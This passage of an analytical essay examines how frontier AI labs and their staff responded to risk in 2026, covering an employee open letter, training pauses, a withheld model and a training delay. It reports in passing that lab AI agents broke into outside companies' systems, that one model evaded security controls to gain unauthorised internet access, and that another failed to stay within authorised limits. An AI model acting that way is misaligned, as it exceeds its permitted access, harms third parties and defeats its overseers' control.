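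If the labs are run by people who see little danger, as the simplest self-selection story holds, this change is what we would expect. Optimists lose nothing by promising to stop while that moment is far off, but the promise looks excessive to them as it approaches. But leaders who fear their rivals might make the same change, and the condition about a lead fits them better, because someone who thought pausing was pointless would have no reason to do it even when ahead. In either case, Anthropic's worried staff did not keep the pledge in place.

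### July: "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

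Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several people who train models signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Carlsmith and Nanda also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. If builders saw little danger, we would instead expect few signatures, mostly from safety teams, and annoyed employers.

The list had 1,224 names a day after publication, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. Thezvi also reproduces Andrew Trask's count, which compares the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

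| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough, partly because the headcounts include recruiters and salespeople, a few of whom signed. If technical staff made up half of each company and supplied nearly all the signatures, about 20% of Anthropic's technical staff and 7% of OpenAI's would have signed. The Google figure may be too high for DeepMind, because the headcount used for Google appears to cover only DeepMind, while some signers work elsewhere in Google.

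People who didn't sign may still be worried. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, shows 267 of the 1,134 signers as anonymous, so others who agreed may have thought it safer not to sign at all. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, which fits the idea that worried people gather at one lab. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so his employees had less to fear from signing.

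The request was also mild enough that people with very different views signed it. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao thinks humanity will not survive unless companies coordinate one. Nate Soares thought the letter was still "softpedaling", especially in its opening promise of a better future. Thezvi replied that stronger wording would have cost signatures.

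The letter is weak evidence that staff can pressure their employers into acting, because staff and executives were asking the government for much the same thing. OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Altman said he had already discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials.

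### August: pauses after the break-ins

The letter appeared about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside companies' systems during tests, paused some of its riskier training too.

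These pauses count against the simplest version of the self-selection story, because unworried builders would probably have fixed the security holes and carried on. But the pauses were short. On 28 August, ten days after announcing its pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which became its most capable public model in September.

### September: Amodei's essay and a withheld model

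By 11 September, Altman had told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Siddiqui links the idea to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security disclosures.

The next day Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

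1. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

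Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leaders who saw little danger would have ignored or mocked the essay. Zuckerberg, who best fits the description of a risk-tolerant optimist, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

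Agreeing with an essay takes little commitment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build its infrastructure and models faster.

OpenAI gave up more in its next decisions. Later in September, one of its internal models got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. On 28 September it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model more powerful than any it had released. Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

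If the simplest story were right, OpenAI would have released the model, especially since it was competing with Anthropic for customers. But businesses don't want software that ignores its instructions, so even an executive who never thought about extinction might have held the model back.

### November: a delay without an incident

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Five days later Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others to stop training new ones. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it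 safe" and that the company had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

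The company announced a delay to its main product eleven days after its listing, which its leaders would have had little reason to do if they weren't worried. Of the year's events, this is the hardest to explain as a reaction to an accident.

### Staff concern and other causes

Most of these decisions had several possible causes.

| Decision | Other likely causes | Sign of staff influence |
|---|---|---|
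| August pauses | Break-ins by both companies' models | Nolan reports that the July letter was part of the reason |
| September calls to slow down | Faster AI progress, the Hugging Face attack, planned share offerings | Coxon had just resigned, and Altman raised a pause at a staff meeting |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests, another security failure | Little direct evidence |
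| November training delay | Security needs, political pressure | Some employees already wanted to stop training new models |

Security incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's two pauses better than staff opinion does, because each pause came soon after a model had escaped its controls. Staff concern may still have affected how the company responded, since a lab whose employees thought the danger trivial would probably have found a shorter pause easier to defend.

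Political pressure was also growing. On 3 September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). By late November a Democratic congresswoman wanted to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. A lab that slows down voluntarily may hope to avoid stricter legal limits. But Trump rejected a slowdown.

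Share offerings could also have pushed the labs in either direction. Alberto mentions a cynical reading of Amodei's September essay as marketing before the listing. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If so, a slowdown that bound everyone would help preserve their lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. The wish to preserve a lead explains the November delay much less well, because Anthropic imposed that delay only on itself.

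Comparing labs gives some support to the idea that worried staff influence what labs do. Anthropic had the largest share of signers, offered to admit evaluators before its rivals did, and delayed a training run even though no accident had forced it to. Thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the letter, and Musk doubted that research would slow. But the leaders of these companies differ as much as their staff do, and the leaders hired the staff, so a cautious leader could have produced both the signatures and the delay.

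### Whether a lab could slow down alone

Geoffrey Irving thinks the labs exaggerate their coordination problem. He told Reuters in September (in the article carried by The Jerusalem Post) that the companies' version of pacing the frontier was "don't speed up a lot". He said anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

The labs answer that whoever slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. The July letter described intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a 30 November essay that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They want shared rules so that caution does not become a disadvantage. Amodei worries mainly that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

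The events of 2026 partly support Irving. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone for a few weeks, and Anthropic still raised a record sum afterwards. But a two-year stop would be very different. A lab that is three months ahead can stop for three months without being overtaken if its rivals keep the same pace. If it stops for longer, it loses the lead, and the world gains time only if the others slow down too. Irving's argument is therefore strongest for the leading lab and for delays shorter than its lead. If the labs' lead is more than a few weeks, they have not yet slowed down for as long as it would allow.

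This disagreement may also affect who stays, because people who reject the coordination argument have a reason to leave that those who accept it lack. When Coxon resigned, he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". If those who answer no tend to quit, the remaining staff will find the argument more convincing than equally informed outsiders do.

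### Two readings of the record

The year's events can be read as showing that self-selection has a weak effect or that developers can overcome it. Few of the people involved behaved as if they thought the danger was small. Hundreds of staff asked for the means to slow down, several chief scientists joined them, and the two leading labs gave up time and at least one product.

On the other reading, builders accept a risk they openly describe. They paused for weeks and then trained larger models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 km/h when he needs to stop the car. Häggström supposes that Anthropic might go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level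 of capability. The 14-day waits would then total 84 days, and researchers could use the previous model during each wait.

Short pauses fit both readings because almost anyone should be willing to make them. Suppose a leader thinks catastrophe would be four times as bad as success would be good, which gives her an acceptance threshold of 20%. If a six-week delay reduces the gain from success by 0.5%, she should accept it if it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. A more risk-tolerant leader, with a threshold of 80%, would need a reduction of only 0.4 points. They would disagree much more about a delay that halved the gain, because she would accept it for a reduction of just over 10 points and he would require more than 40.

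The labs' record of keeping their promises is better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi says the labs are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Neither company has said how large a risk would make it stop.

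Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. A halt that bound every country would remove only the first reason. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, he is closer to someone who accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits than to Carlsmith, who sees no viable justification for continuing except that others may build AI anyway.

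Amodei would object to that description because he thinks the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed, and that builders can make it very small with the right choices. On this view, his 25% estimate describes a danger he expects careful work to reduce, and the size of gamble he would accept remains unknown.

The delayed training run may be a better test. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. A prompt start would fit either reading, but a delay of many months while OpenAI kept training would be hard to explain under the second.
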